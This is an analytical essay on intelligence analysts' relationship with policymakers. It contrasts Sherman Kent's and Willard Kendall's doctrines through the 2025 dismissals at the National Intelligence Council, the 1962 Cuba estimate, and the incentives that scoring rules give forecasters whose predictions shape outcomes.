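Gabbard's office released the memo on 5 May in response to a freedom of information request. On 13 May she removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her officials told the *Washington Examiner* that whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda (*Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council*, carried by Colorado Politics, 2025). HSToday's *Gabbard Fires 'Deep State' Heads of National Intelligence Council* summarises a Fox News report that quoted whistleblowers describing the pair as "radically opposed to Trump."

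Analysts can be partisans. In SMU's interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner counts it as politicization when analysts let their own views colour their findings. Nixon suspected the CIA of this and blamed it for his defeat in 1960, believing that it had quietly encouraged the myth that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. According to Rovner, such suspicions feed themselves because leaders who expect sabotage demand the "right" answer, analysts see the demand as manipulation, and both sides become more distrustful.

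There is little public evidence for the charge in this case. AP reported that Gabbard's office gave no examples of the officials' opposition to Trump. The White House had asked for the first assessment, and the council delivered it before the proclamation it was later accused of undermining. The second memo includes the FBI's dissent, explains how analysts weighed the disputed sources, and lists signs that would change their minds. Collins and Langan-Riekhof may have disliked the president, but that would not make the finding wrong, and an outsider can assess the memo's reasoning without knowing how the analysts voted.

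An official in Gabbard's office made a better argument to FactCheck.org. The official said the FBI knew more about the gang because it investigated the gang inside the United States, while the other agencies were limited to foreign intelligence and had assigned few resources to it. Venezuela, the official added, was "aiding and abetting" the gang by letting it flourish, much as the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda. The council agreed that conditions in Venezuela helped the gang. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether tolerating a gang amounts to directing it. That question is about what a statute means, and rewriting an intelligence assessment is a poor way to settle it.

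Gabbard also moved the council from its offices at the CIA into her own organisation, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*. Her officials said this would prevent politicization. Sherman Kent would have expected the reverse, but the move may matter less than it appears, since Gabbard had been able to dismiss the council's leaders while they still worked in a CIA building.

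### What distance can protect

A dispute in the summer of 2025 is some evidence against the idea that closeness brings agreement. In June the Defense Intelligence Agency judged, in an early, low-confidence report, that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months. Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" the sites, and the CIA's director soon said that Iran would need years to rebuild. The agency belonged to the department that had carried out the bombing, yet it produced an unwelcome estimate. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Hegseth may have had other reasons, but analysts elsewhere could infer that unwelcome estimates put careers at risk.

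The Venezuelan case gives Sherman Kent some support. The analysts belonged to a professional body outside the policy offices, and they kept their main judgement when they were forced to revise their work. But the pressure came down their own chain of command, so Kent's later advice to stay away from "downtown" would not have helped them. Their protection failed because a political appointee could remove the chair. Giving the chair a fixed term, or requiring someone else to approve a dismissal, would address that weakness more directly than moving analysts further from policymakers. Rovner's cases cannot show whether such rules work, because in every American case the president could replace the head of intelligence.

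No such rule would stop an analyst who has watched these dismissals from writing "may be directing" instead of "is not directing" in the next assessment. Nobody would need to email him to ask for the change, and a reader of the finished paper could not tell that he had made it.

Kendall's theory gives a more awkward answer. He wanted analysts to help elected leaders achieve their aims, and he distrusted experts whom voters could not remove, so he might have sympathized somewhat with a president who suspected his analysts of obstruction. The analysts' duty to this president depends on which of his aims they were serving. If the president wanted to stop the gang, he needed to know that Maduro did not control it, because threatening Maduro would then do little good. If he wanted to defend the deportations in court, a false assessment might have served him better than a true one. Kendall's best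 reply is that judges, members of Congress and voters also form their picture of the world from such papers, and analysts who mislead them for a president's benefit leave them less able to govern.

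## Is analysis written at a distance used?

Kendall thought policymakers would not tell analysts what they needed unless the analysts first offered them more than description. Kent hoped constant effort could bring the two sides together without analysts having to offer more first. The CIA's first four decades provide some evidence of who was right, but the effects of changing ideas about what analysts should do are hard to separate from those of changes in presidents, staff and even the location of the office.

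### What officials wanted from analysts

Soon after Kendall's review appeared, Roger Hilsman, a Yale scholar who later headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked officials what they wanted from analysts. According to Kent's later summary of the answers, officials were very grateful for facts but not at all grateful for estimates.

Hilsman (1952), in *Intelligence and Policy-making in Foreign Affairs*, reports some of the interviews in his footnotes. One official thought analysts lacked the experience to make policy but should feel free to pass on a hunch, as a seasoned policeman might sense a riot coming on a quiet street. He said their main job was still to get the facts. Another official, whose view was in the minority, wanted deep studies of countries such as Indonesia and called the demand for current news a curse. He said one of the best analysts had just resigned because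 a scholar could no longer work there.

Most officials wanted roughly what the CIA's founders had promised them. Allen Dulles, who later ran the agency, told the Senate in 1947 that it "should have nothing to do with policy" and should supply "the unvarnished facts."

Hilsman thought this division of labour could not work. An official considering a course of action has a theory about what it will achieve and needs the facts that bear on that theory. Hilsman concluded of the official that "it is he and only he who can know what data are needed." When Clayton asked Congress for relief money, the frequency of famine in China mattered because the aid might become permanent. An analyst who didn't know that might have sent him only that year's harvest figures.

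Kent would have told the analyst to ask the official what he needs. Hilsman replied that an official often has no time to wait for a request to pass through the "liaison" machinery, and that if he works partly by intuition, he may not know what he needs either. The analyst can then do nothing, collect material that may be irrelevant, or resort to "a mild form of interorganizational espionage" to find out what the policy office is planning.

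This is a good argument for Kendall's view that analysts should think about what their government could do. Hilsman had read Kendall's review and cites it on the harm done by favouring history over other disciplines. But Hilsman went too far in saying that only the official can know which facts are needed. An official can tell analysts what he is trying to decide, but he may overlook facts that bear on the decision. If he were drafting a protest about Great Frusina's missionaries, for example, he would never think to ask whether one of them was a geologist.

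### Three presidents and one office

President Eisenhower discussed foreign policy at regular meetings of the National Security Council. Davis says that National Intelligence Estimates went into the briefing books or helped to shape them, so officials who had to speak in front of the president had a reason to read the estimates and to try to inform them beforehand. Robert Cutler, who ran the council's staff work for Eisenhower, thought the system succeeded. In *Intelligence as Foundation for Policy*, he calls intelligence an "integral and in fact basic element" in making national security policy. He was describing a process he had managed, and he may have overrated its effect on decisions.

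Personal connections also helped. Allen Dulles ran the CIA while his brother John Foster Dulles was secretary of state. The head of CIA analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning had been at Harvard Law School together, and for part of the decade they shared the drive to work.

The evidence from this period counts against Kendall's prediction. Analysts got guidance without offering the kind of analysis he wanted, because the president's routine gave officials a reason to guide them and because people at the top knew one another.

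President Kennedy worked more informally than Eisenhower, and analysis often arrived too late to help. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis for part of the 1960s, described the difference at a 1963 staff meeting that Davis attended. He compared policymaking under Eisenhower to American football, where the analysts got a play in every huddle, and policymaking under Kennedy to basketball, where the players never stopped moving. Cline wanted the agency to rely more on memoranda and less on Kent's formal estimates. Chester Cooper, who had been Kent's deputy, went to work for Cline largely because he disagreed with Kent about relations with policymakers.

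Under President Nixon, policymakers bypassed analysis much more often. CIA historian Donald Steury describes the decline of Kent's office in his introduction to Kent (1994), *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection of Kent's essays. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained that he had to fight his way through "Talmudic" documents to find out what they meant, and his staff began producing its own intelligence reports. By then, Steury says, critics were questioning whether the estimates were useful at all more than whether they were right.

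When Kissinger became secretary of state, he thought no better of the department's own intelligence bureau than he did of the CIA. Its analysts now worked for him, but that did not get them his attention. Moving analysts closer to a leader will not help much if he doesn't want their advice.

Kent ran the same office under Eisenhower and Kennedy, so the contrast suggests that a leader's way of working can matter more than what analysts believe about their role. But the CIA also moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s, and Davis thinks its analysts became more inward-looking and self-satisfied, and expected good work to get attention without guidance. Analysts who believe that are unlikely to adjust when a new president changes the pace.

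Heidenrich (2007), in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, is less critical of the separation. He argues that it worked throughout the Cold War because every president from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush had watched the conflict begin as an adult and knew which countries mattered, so analysts only had to supplement what he knew. This may explain why the arrangement lasted, but Nixon knew a great deal about foreign affairs and was one of the least receptive readers of the estimates. A president who already has his own view of the Soviet Union may feel less need for the analysts' view.

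### Kent's reply to Hilsman

Kent responded to Hilsman's findings in a talk in London in September 1966. The CIA's classified journal printed it in 1968 as "Estimates and Influence," and a version appeared in the *Foreign Service Journal* the next year.

Kent compared an estimate to a pyramid. The base consists of facts, such as that a new aircraft seen in a photograph is a bomber. The upper part is reasoning about what analysts can't see, such as the bomber's range and how many bombs it can carry. Analysts usually know more of the facts than their readers do, but once they share them, any intelligent official can reason from them and be "his own estimator whenever he wishes to invest the time." Officials therefore had good reason to value the facts more than the reasoning.

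Officials also had worse reasons for ignoring estimates. Kent imagined an estimate on the "Banana Republics" reaching several officials. Mr A, the expert, agrees with it and wonders why anyone needed to write it. Mr B calls it misleading because it undermines a policy he has been promoting. A third official knows that the cotton lobby or the budget will settle the matter, and is amused that analysts thought the situation abroad would affect the decision.

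Kent answered with the example of Mr C, who knows no more than a layman but has to take part in the decision. The president and members of his staff are often in this position. The estimate gives Mr C something to weigh against the arguments of experts who want to persuade him, and it forces Mr B to argue better. Kendall had accused Kent of neglecting "politically responsible laymen." By 1966 Kent was defending estimates because they helped such people, though mainly by improving the debate in front of them rather than by showing them what the United States could change.

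This defence works only if Mr C reads the estimate. Steury objects that Kent did not think the recipient was necessarily the best judge of whether an estimate was unnecessary or irrelevant. Steury thinks the office's objectivity eventually became "intellectual arrogance." Kent was right that Mr A's opinion shouldn't settle the matter, since Mr A already knew the subject. But an office that discounts its readers' complaints needs some other way to tell whether it is helping anyone, and Kent did not propose one.

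Kent also lowered his expectations. In 1949 he had called intelligence useless if policymakers ignored it. Now he told his audience to aim for relevance and, above all, credibility, rather than influence. He thought policymakers would sometimes ignore even good analysis for domestic reasons that analysts knew little about, such as pressure from a lobby. He only wanted policymakers to feel "thoroughly uncomfortable" when they did.

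Kent's practice at the CIA seemed to conflict with his advice to be relevant. In an unpublished memoir, he seemed proud that he had never bothered to find out where key policymakers stood on the questions his office was assessing. An incident Ford recounts may help explain this. A director of central intelligence rebuked Kent in front of the other agencies for not consulting the policy officials who "really knew" a situation, and ordered him to see them and rewrite the estimate. The director later admitted that the original had been right. Ford heard this from Kent and others who were there, but he did not share Kent's distrust of policymakers. He wrote in 1980 that in some years analysts had worked closely with them without losing their independence.

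### When a warning counts

Kent asked more of analysts and policymakers when the subject was warning. Davis (2003), in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, quotes the handwritten notes for two talks Kent gave at the Defense Intelligence School in 1971. Kent told his students that a warning is not complete until the person warned "hears, believes, and acts." Calling colleagues together to discuss the threat was enough to count as acting, even if the policymaker sent no troops.

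Kent thought policymakers were too far from analysts to use their work reliably. Analysts dread failing to warn of a disaster, so they tend to warn too often. Policymakers know this, and they already have full-time jobs. Kent estimated that even a minor crisis in a small country might mean meetings and cables for a hundred officials. He said giving a warning was much easier than preparing for the event.

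Officials can lose patience even with an analyst who never exaggerates. Suppose he warns of ten crises and correctly gives each a one-in-five chance. On average, eight won't happen. The warnings may still be worth giving, since one missed crisis could do more harm than ten rounds of meetings, but the officials will remember the eight they prepared for unnecessarily. Kent feared that analysts stung by a false alarm would keep quiet about a real danger, after which their credibility "may be cooked for good."

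Kent came close to Kendall's standard when he made action part of the definition of warning. Under that definition, an analyst could see a coup coming, describe it accurately and still not have completed a warning. Kent knew that an analyst could jolt a reluctant official into acting by claiming more than the evidence supported, but he advised against it: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent."

Kent's main remedy was more conversation between analysts and policymakers. Davis went further and proposed making policymakers partly responsible for warning. They would help choose which threats to watch and which signs would show that danger was growing. An official who had agreed in June that a certain troop movement would be alarming would find it harder to dismiss that movement in September. The proposal seems sensible, though Davis gives no example of a government that has tried it.

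In the same lectures, Kent described cases in which analysts and policymakers had been too close, meaning that they believed the same thing. Both had been slow to see Soviet interest in Egypt in 1955 and the split between Moscow and Beijing. The worst case was Cuba. After the discovery of the missiles in 1962, Kent asked four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had thought of his office's mistaken estimate, and all four said they had believed it.

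The experts may have reached that view without Kent's estimate, so their answers don't prove that it influenced anyone. They do show that persuading readers to believe an estimate is not always a success. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, doubted the estimate and pressed for the reconnaissance flights that found the missiles.

### Gates and his critics

Robert Gates ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, with the support of the agency's director, William Casey. He had worked on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and had seen policymakers scorn what analysts sent them. According to Davis, Gates complained that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own.

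Gates wanted every assessment to explain what its main judgements meant for American policy, and preferably to point out a threat or opportunity facing its readers. He wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers," where they could learn what the government was trying to do and who was involved.

Many analysts resisted, partly because they preferred the work they had been trained to do. Davis was then teaching a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures that Casey and Gates had commissioned. His students, experienced analysts and junior managers, regularly cited Sherman Kent in opposing Gates's attempts to bring them closer to policymakers. They had in mind Kent's warning to stay away from "downtown," but in 1949 Kent had also insisted, as Gates did now, that analysts had to know the minds of the people they served.

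Analysts came to write many more informal memoranda for particular officials and briefed more officials in person. The agency also set up centres on terrorism and narcotics where analysts worked beside the people who collected intelligence and ran operations.

Analysts offered more and policymakers asked for more, but this doesn't clearly vindicate Kendall. Davis says the agency did not widely adopt Kendall's particular recommendation, which was to identify what the United States could influence. The extra requests seem to have come mostly from better service, such as shorter papers written for a known reader. Later, the CIA also benefited from having a president, George H. W. Bush, who had once run the agency and liked to ask it questions.

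In 1991 Bush nominated Gates to be director of central intelligence, and former colleagues complained about him at the Senate hearings. Melvin Goodman, a former analyst of Soviet affairs, accused Gates of slanting work to suit Casey, for example by promoting a case that Moscow was behind the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II. Harold Ford, who had written the tribute to Kent, also testified against him. Gates denied the charges in detail and said analysts had mistaken tough review of their work for political pressure. The Senate confirmed him by 64 to 31.

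The vote did not settle who was right about the papers. A good editor and a biased one can both return a draft with the comment that the evidence is thin, and the analyst may be unable to tell which kind of editor he has. To find out, one would have to compare drafts on many subjects and see whether the editor demanded more evidence for conclusions that Casey disliked.

The dispute is also a poor test of Gates's doctrine. Analysts could explain what a judgement meant for American policy without changing it. Goodman accused Gates of changing judgements, which Gates could have done under Kent's rules too, because he ran the review process. Steury nonetheless sees a pattern in the complaints, which shifted from irrelevance to politicization once the CIA replaced Kent's office with a system meant to be more relevant.

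Serving policymakers more closely also left analysts less time for long-term work, a problem that attracted less attention than the hearings. Officials who can easily reach an analyst tend to ask about the day's news. Heidenrich cites a survey of several hundred analysts in which one recalled that some fifteen years earlier he could spend 60% of his time on long-term work, and said that the figure was now between 20% and 25%. This is one person's memory, but Heidenrich quotes several others with similar complaints, and an official in Hilsman's interviews also cursed current intelligence.

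### Opportunity analysis

In the late 1980s Roy Godson, who coordinated the Consortium for the Study of Intelligence, an academic group, revived Kendall's idea as *opportunities-oriented analysis*. Davis describes it as work on factors the United States can influence to reduce threats and improve its prospects. He says it appeals especially to people who have served on the staffs of senior leaders. They must act on a problem by the end of the day and find it irritating to receive only a description of it.

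The best early example comes from Kent's wartime organisation. In 1943 and 1944, economists from its research branch worked at the American embassy in London in a group called the Enemy Objectives Unit. They studied the German war economy to find where bombing would do the most damage. According to Heidenrich, their analyses led the Allies to bomb fighter factories and then, once the German air force was weaker, oil production. The resulting fuel shortage grounded most of the air force and stranded thousands of tanks and trucks. Others had thought of attacking oil, but the economists' evidence helped persuade the commanders to try it.

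The economists worked close to the people who would use their analysis and identified what those people could change, as Kendall later asked analysts to do. Everyone in London also already agreed on the aim, an advantage that peacetime analysts often lack.

Robert Blackwill, a senior director on the National Security Council staff, was a customer for the newer style of support. Davis cites remarks Blackwill made at Harvard in 1990 praising CIA analysts for their enterprise and knowledge in supporting policymaking during 1989 and 1990. Blackwill added that he had made a considerable effort to build good working relations with them. One satisfied official can't show how most officials felt, and his praise may reflect his own effort as much as the analysts' work. A busier or less patient official might have received much less useful work from the same people.

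### Does distance explain the neglect?

Brown believes that Kent's separation of analysts from policymakers is a large part of why policymakers ignore analysis. Citing one of Kent's contemporaries and several later writers, he says that officials make most policy decisions without input from intelligence. He argues that analysts who hand down judgements from outside look like critics with nothing at stake. He thinks they could join in from the beginning without losing their integrity, just as doctors and lawyers still give their clients bad news.

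Brown is right that analysts can be honest with people they work beside every day. But a lawyer openly represents one side, while an intelligence service has to inform officials who disagree with one another. Davis values an independent service partly because it offers those officials a "level playing field."

Officials may ignore analysis because it duplicates their own work rather than because it is written at a distance. Hilsman suggested that policy offices may receive the information sooner and make their own assessment first, and that even if they don't, they will have to make one eventually and may be too busy to read somebody else's. Stephen Marrin, whose work on closeness Rovner used, has likewise argued that strategic analysis has little influence on American foreign policy partly because decision-makers assess the same situations themselves.

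If duplication is the problem, moving analysts into the next room won't solve it. They have to know something the official doesn't, or do work he has no time to do. A detailed study of an ethnic conflict that nobody in the policy office has followed would qualify. So would a list of ways the government could affect the conflict, if the official hadn't already drawn one up.

Brown also argues that Kent's method suits a time when information was scarce. Anthony Olcott made a related argument in the CIA's journal in 2009, suggesting that the digital age was a reason to revisit Kendall and George Pettee, another early writer on intelligence. Kent's pyramid supports this argument better than Brown does. If analysts' advantage is mainly that they know more facts, they lose much of it when officials can look up the facts themselves. They keep some of it because, as Heidenrich points out, much detailed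 and accurate information is not on the internet. Kent's wartime colleagues used trade journals, statistical abstracts and company files, and somebody still has to know where to find such information.

### Separating the roles

Davis thought the CIA could use both doctrines if it separated the two kinds of work. The agency would keep an independent body of analysts with time to study subjects that might suddenly become important. Some of them would occasionally leave that work to help policymakers directly.

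A small number of analysts already spent a year or two on loan to a policy office, where they did its ordinary work and learned what it needed from intelligence. Davis asked why an analyst could not do the same for a week, or even a day, to help draft a policy or carry it out. His condition was that nobody should present the result as an intelligence assessment.

Under that rule, the reader knows whether a paper is advice or an estimate. If an analyst on loan to the White House writes that American aid could keep a French government in power, the president can treat the paper as advice from someone trying to help him. If the CIA then estimates that the government will probably fall anyway, he can compare the two.

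The label does less to keep the analyst from advocating the policy he helped draft. When he returned to the CIA, he could tell his colleagues what he had done and let one of them judge the policy. Davis does not discuss this option, which would be difficult in a small office with only one expert on France.

His plan also depends on policymakers. He wanted them to say clearly what they needed, starting with the president's office, and he thought they would benefit from training in how to work with analysts. The government later adopted something like the last suggestion. According to CIA's *Intelligence Community Policymaker Integration*, the office of the director of national intelligence has produced orientation materials for new policy officials since 2009, including a briefing on how to use the intelligence agencies, though attending the briefing does not ensure that an official will consult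 analysts.

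## Can foreign events be forecast without analysing one's own government's choices?

Analysts have to assume something about American policy before they can forecast what another country will do, whether they are on loan to the White House or never leave CIA headquarters. Suppose a French government has an 80% chance of lasting the year if it receives American aid and a 40% chance if it does not. An analyst who puts its chances at 60% has in effect assumed that the United States is as likely to send the aid as to withhold it. A colleague could agree with that analyst about everything in France and still put the chances at 40%, by assuming that Congress will not approve the aid.

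The same arithmetic applies to any event that American policy affects:

P(event) = P(event if the US acts) × P(the US acts) + P(event if it does not) × P(it does not)

The analyst can decline to discuss American policy, but he can't calculate the total on the left without some view of how likely the US is to act. Unless a policymaker has asked him to compare alternatives, Kent's analyst reports the total without stating that view, and he may not notice that he holds one. Kendall's analyst makes a contingent prediction, which is meant to show what outside action can change, so he reports the 80% and the 40% separately. A president deciding whether to send the aid needs both numbers, because he can't work out from the 60% alone what difference the aid would make.

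Kent recognised in 1949 that some forecasts of foreign events depend on one's own government's choices. *Beacon and Warning* quotes his book, which gives experts the job of estimating other states' "probable responses to acts which we ourselves plan to initiate." That covers plans policymakers have already made and shared with analysts. But foreign leaders also act on what they expect Washington to do, even when they are wrong or expect something nobody there has planned.

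Analysts can forecast many foreign events without considering their own government's choices, because those choices have little effect on the outcome. American policy does not affect the French harvest, for example. The Canadian analysts whose accuracy Mandel and Barnes measured wrote about the Middle East and Africa, where probably few of the outcomes depended on Canadian policy. Forecasting was much harder for an American analyst writing about Moscow in 1962, because Soviet actions depended far more on what Washington did.

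### What the estimators assumed about Cuba

On 19 September 1962, after a steep rise in Soviet military deliveries to Cuba, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special estimate that Kent's office had drafted. On 14 October, an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on the island.

The estimators had considered missiles and decided that Moscow was unlikely to send them. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

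1. Moscow values Cuba mainly for political reasons, and is sending arms to keep Fidel Castro's government in power.
2. An offensive base in Cuba might provoke the United States to intervene, which would defeat that purpose.
3. Soviet leaders recognise this.
4. They have avoided comparable risks in the past.
5. They will therefore probably not build such a base.

The second and third steps are about the United States, so Kent's office did consider American conduct. The estimators also wrote that whether Moscow sent lesser offensive weapons, such as light bombers, would depend heavily on whether it thought it could do so without an American military reaction. They conceded that medium-range missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely and that either one would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date."

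The third step was the weak one. The estimators wrote that the Soviets "evidently" recognised the danger of American intervention, but gave no evidence that they did. They were also oddly distant about the danger to Castro, describing it only as something the Cubans and Soviets "conceive to be a danger." An analyst who studies only foreign countries, and not American policy, can write that sentence without finding out whether the danger is real.

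An estimate from that January, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces in part, had come closer to the Soviet motive. It said that Moscow could use bases in Cuba to threaten North America or to strengthen the deterrent against American military action in the Caribbean, but judged such bases unlikely "for some time to come."

### Right about Washington, wrong about Moscow

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion about offensive weapons in Cuba but defended its reasoning. He wrote that it had no direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers in Cuba that could be related to such weapons. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have made the office reconsider, and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly shown other ground reports to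 be wrong.

Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on precedent. They considered how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba, and assumed Moscow knew about the anger. Kent said his office had missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba because it "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

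Kennedy reacted to the missiles in Cuba as strongly as the estimators had expected, and Khrushchev withdrew them. Kent thought this gave their misjudgment of Soviet intentions an "ex post facto validation," because they had read the American mood correctly.

In making this defence, Kent seems to have conceded more than he intended. His office was right about what the United States would do, but its forecast depended on what Moscow thought the United States would do, and it was wrong about that. Suppose Khrushchev stood to gain 1 if the missiles stayed and lose 3 if the Americans forced them out. He would go ahead if he thought the chance that the missiles would be forced out was below 25%. An analyst in Washington who knows that the chance is 80%, and assumes Khrushchev knows it too, will confidently predict restraint. But if Khrushchev thinks the chance is 20%, he will send the missiles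 without being reckless or irrational.

Three outside consultants reached much the same conclusion in July 1963, after John McCone, the director of central intelligence, asked them to review the estimates in light of Cuba. They thought the doctrine that Moscow avoided grave risks was probably correct, but that the estimators had missed a possible change in the Kremlin's view of American resolve. They also pointed out that leaders accept more risk for a larger prize. In the example above, if Khrushchev stood to gain 3 instead of 1, he would go ahead at any chance below 50%. Until early September 1962, the estimators kept saying that missiles in Cuba would add little to Soviet strength, although they already knew that the Soviets had few long-range missiles at home.

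In *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process* (Kirkpatrick, 1963), the consultants reached a conclusion close to Kendall's. They urged estimators to be bolder about the effects of American policy on the rest of the world, and said that an intelligence officer was handicapped as long as he "may not take relevant United States policies fully into account." They thought estimators avoided the subject because it could lead to implied criticism of American policy. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's executive director, agreed on this point in his covering memorandum, though much of their work disappointed him. He also worried that the consultants were too closely associated with Kent's board. If they were, their criticism of its habits is more credible, because they had little reason to invent it.

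Later evidence complicates their explanation. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a review of Kent's defence, agrees that nobody tested the assumption that the Soviets were aware of American anger. But Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive rather than weak. He feared an invasion of Cuba and expected the missiles, once operational, to prevent one.

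The two explanations lead to opposite advice. If Moscow doubted American resolve, a blunt private warning in the spring of 1962 might have stopped the missiles. If Moscow expected an invasion, the same warning could have made the missiles look more necessary, and a promise to leave Castro alone might have worked better. Kennedy did issue public warnings in September, but the Soviet decision was already months old. Kendall's analyst would have had to tell the president whether to warn or reassure Moscow, and in 1962 nobody had the evidence to choose. Stating the assumption about American policy would have shown that the estimate lacked this evidence, without supplying it.

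### Would closer analysts have known better?

Brown argues that Kent's team could not imagine Khrushchev gambling in response to American overreach, and that it did not know about the overreach because it was so independent of policymaking. His example of overreach is the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev called intolerable.

The example is poor because the Jupiters were public knowledge. An analyst could know they were in Turkey without White House access, but would also have had to think that they mattered to Moscow. Max Holland, in an article on the delay in finding the Cuban missiles, lists Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiters among the administration's great secrets, but Kennedy made that promise at the end of the crisis.

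A better example from Holland's list is Operation Mongoose, the continuing effort to subvert Castro's government, which the administration was also hiding. An analyst who knew about it would have had good reason to take Castro's fears seriously and to ask what else Moscow might do to protect him. Kent does not mention the operation in his article, which the CIA originally classified as secret, and it is unclear whether his staff knew. If they didn't, Brown is right that separation hid something important from them, though the reason may have been secrecy about covert operations, which would also have kept most officials in the policy offices from knowing.

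Kent's best evidence against Brown is that the four Soviet experts he questioned after the crisis had also believed the estimate. Charles Bohlen, Llewellyn Thompson, George Kennan and Foy Kohler all served as ambassador in Moscow. They had worked in policy for years and knew far more than Kent's staff about dealing with Soviet leaders. Their agreement with the estimate makes it hard to argue that analysts would have avoided the mistake by working more closely with policymakers.

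Kent described the four experts' answers in a draft letter of December 1971, so the evidence relies on a nine-year-old memory, but it is more believable because the experts' admission was embarrassing. Their answers show only that expertise on Moscow was not enough. Kent does not say what the four knew about American operations against Cuba. Contact with the experts would have given analysts a second opinion about the Soviet Union, but the analysts may have needed information about the United States.

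In his lectures of the early 1970s, Kent called the problem "vested intellectual positions." When an estimate first appears, he said, everyone remembers that "probable" means odds of about three to one. Later people forget the one chance in four that it is wrong, especially readers, who tend to take an estimate as a yes or a no. He thought the worst case was a "Siamese twin," an estimate that matches what policymakers already believe, because neither side has a reason to reopen it. Davis quotes Kent as saying of two earlier failures, over Egypt and China, that "our estimate of Soviet policy became less flexible than Soviet policy per se."

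McCone disagreed with the estimate, but he was away when the agencies approved it and had little beyond intuition to offer. Kent thought the agencies and most of Kennedy's advisers would have opposed McCone even if he had been in Washington and had reached the president.

Kent doubted that anything could be done about shared beliefs. Davis suggests assigning someone to argue McCone's case from the available evidence, or working through how Moscow might weigh the risks and benefits. The 1963 consultants had considered official devil's advocates and rejected them, because nobody can be sceptical all the time and a man paid to dissent would have little influence. Their objection applies less to a single exercise than to a permanent job. If Kent had told an analyst in August to write the strongest case for expecting missiles, the analyst would have had to ask why Moscow might think it could get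 away with deploying them, and so to consider American policy.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose Kent's office had warned Kennedy in the spring of 1962 that missiles were likely, Kennedy had deterred Khrushchev, and no missiles had arrived. Critics could then have called the warning a false alarm. Nobody could have proved them wrong, because nobody would have known what Khrushchev would have done without the deterrence. An analyst who really had raised a false alarm could likewise claim that his warning had worked.

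Sometimes no single forecast can be right. Say there is a 60% chance that Moscow will send missiles if Kennedy does nothing and a 10% chance if he acts, and he will act if the analysts put the chance at 50% or more. If they forecast 50% or more, he acts, and the true chance is 10%. If they forecast anything lower, he does nothing, and the true chance is 60%. Kendall's analyst avoids this problem by reporting that the chance is 60% without action and 10% with it, which stays true whatever Kennedy does.

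The problem disappears if the reader's response varies gradually with the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can still come true when people react to it, provided that their reaction is continuous. If Kennedy's chance of acting equals whatever probability the analysts announce, they can announce 40%. He then acts with 40% probability, and the overall chance of missiles is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%.

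Other cases have more than one accurate forecast. In the French example, suppose Washington sends aid only to governments that its analysts expect to survive. If they forecast an 80% chance of survival, the aid goes out and the chance is 80%, but if they forecast 40%, no aid is sent and the chance is 40%. Both forecasts are honest and correct, but France is much better off with the first. *Beacon and Warning* gives a Cold War version in which a hawkish estimate of Soviet policy leads to a tougher American policy, and the Soviets respond by spending more on arms, which would make the estimators look perceptive.

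Grading analysts for accuracy gives them a reason, possibly a bad one, to choose one such forecast over another. The Brier score, where lower is better, improves when the outcome is easier to predict. If the French government's chance of surviving without aid were 10% instead of 40%, an analyst would expect a score of 0.16 if he announced that it would probably survive and 0.09 if he announced that it would probably fall. He could improve his record by making a truthful forecast that brought down an ally.

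Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest, even under scoring rules that reward honesty when the forecast has no effect. In the example where Kennedy's chance of acting matches the forecast, an analyst would get the best expected score by forecasting 42.5%, although the true chance would then be just under 39%. That error is small, but they showed that larger ones are possible.

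### Grading advice when leaders try only one policy

Kendall's method of stating a separate forecast for each choice removes the confusion about what the analyst is claiming, but it makes the analyst's work harder to check. The president either sends the aid or doesn't, so the forecast for the other choice is never tested.

A dishonest adviser can exploit this. Suppose a leader is choosing between policy A, which has a 50% chance of success, and policy B, which has a 5% chance. The adviser knows these odds. The leader asks him for both probabilities, picks the policy with the higher reported probability, and later grades only the forecast for that policy.

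If the adviser honestly rates A at 50% and B at 5%, the leader picks A. The forecast is off by 0.5 whether A succeeds or fails, so the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser instead rates A at 1% and B at its true 5%, the leader picks B, and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. This cuts the adviser's expected penalty by four-fifths but lowers the leader's chance of success from 50% to 5%.

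The leader would have trouble discovering the lie, because it was only about A, which nobody tried. If the adviser did the same thing a hundred times, about five of the policies the leader picked would succeed, as forecast, and the adviser's calibration would look perfect. He has an incentive to steer the leader towards whichever policy has the most predictable result. This does no harm when that policy is almost certain to succeed, but here it is almost certain to fail.

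The pay of Kent's staff did not depend on the accuracy of their forecasts, and most analysts would be ashamed to favour a policy just to improve their forecasting record. But an analyst who cares about his record may, without being dishonest, feel more comfortable with a cautious policy whose disappointing results he can foresee than with a bold one that could go either way. Kent's analyst faces this temptation whenever a policymaker asks him to compare alternatives.

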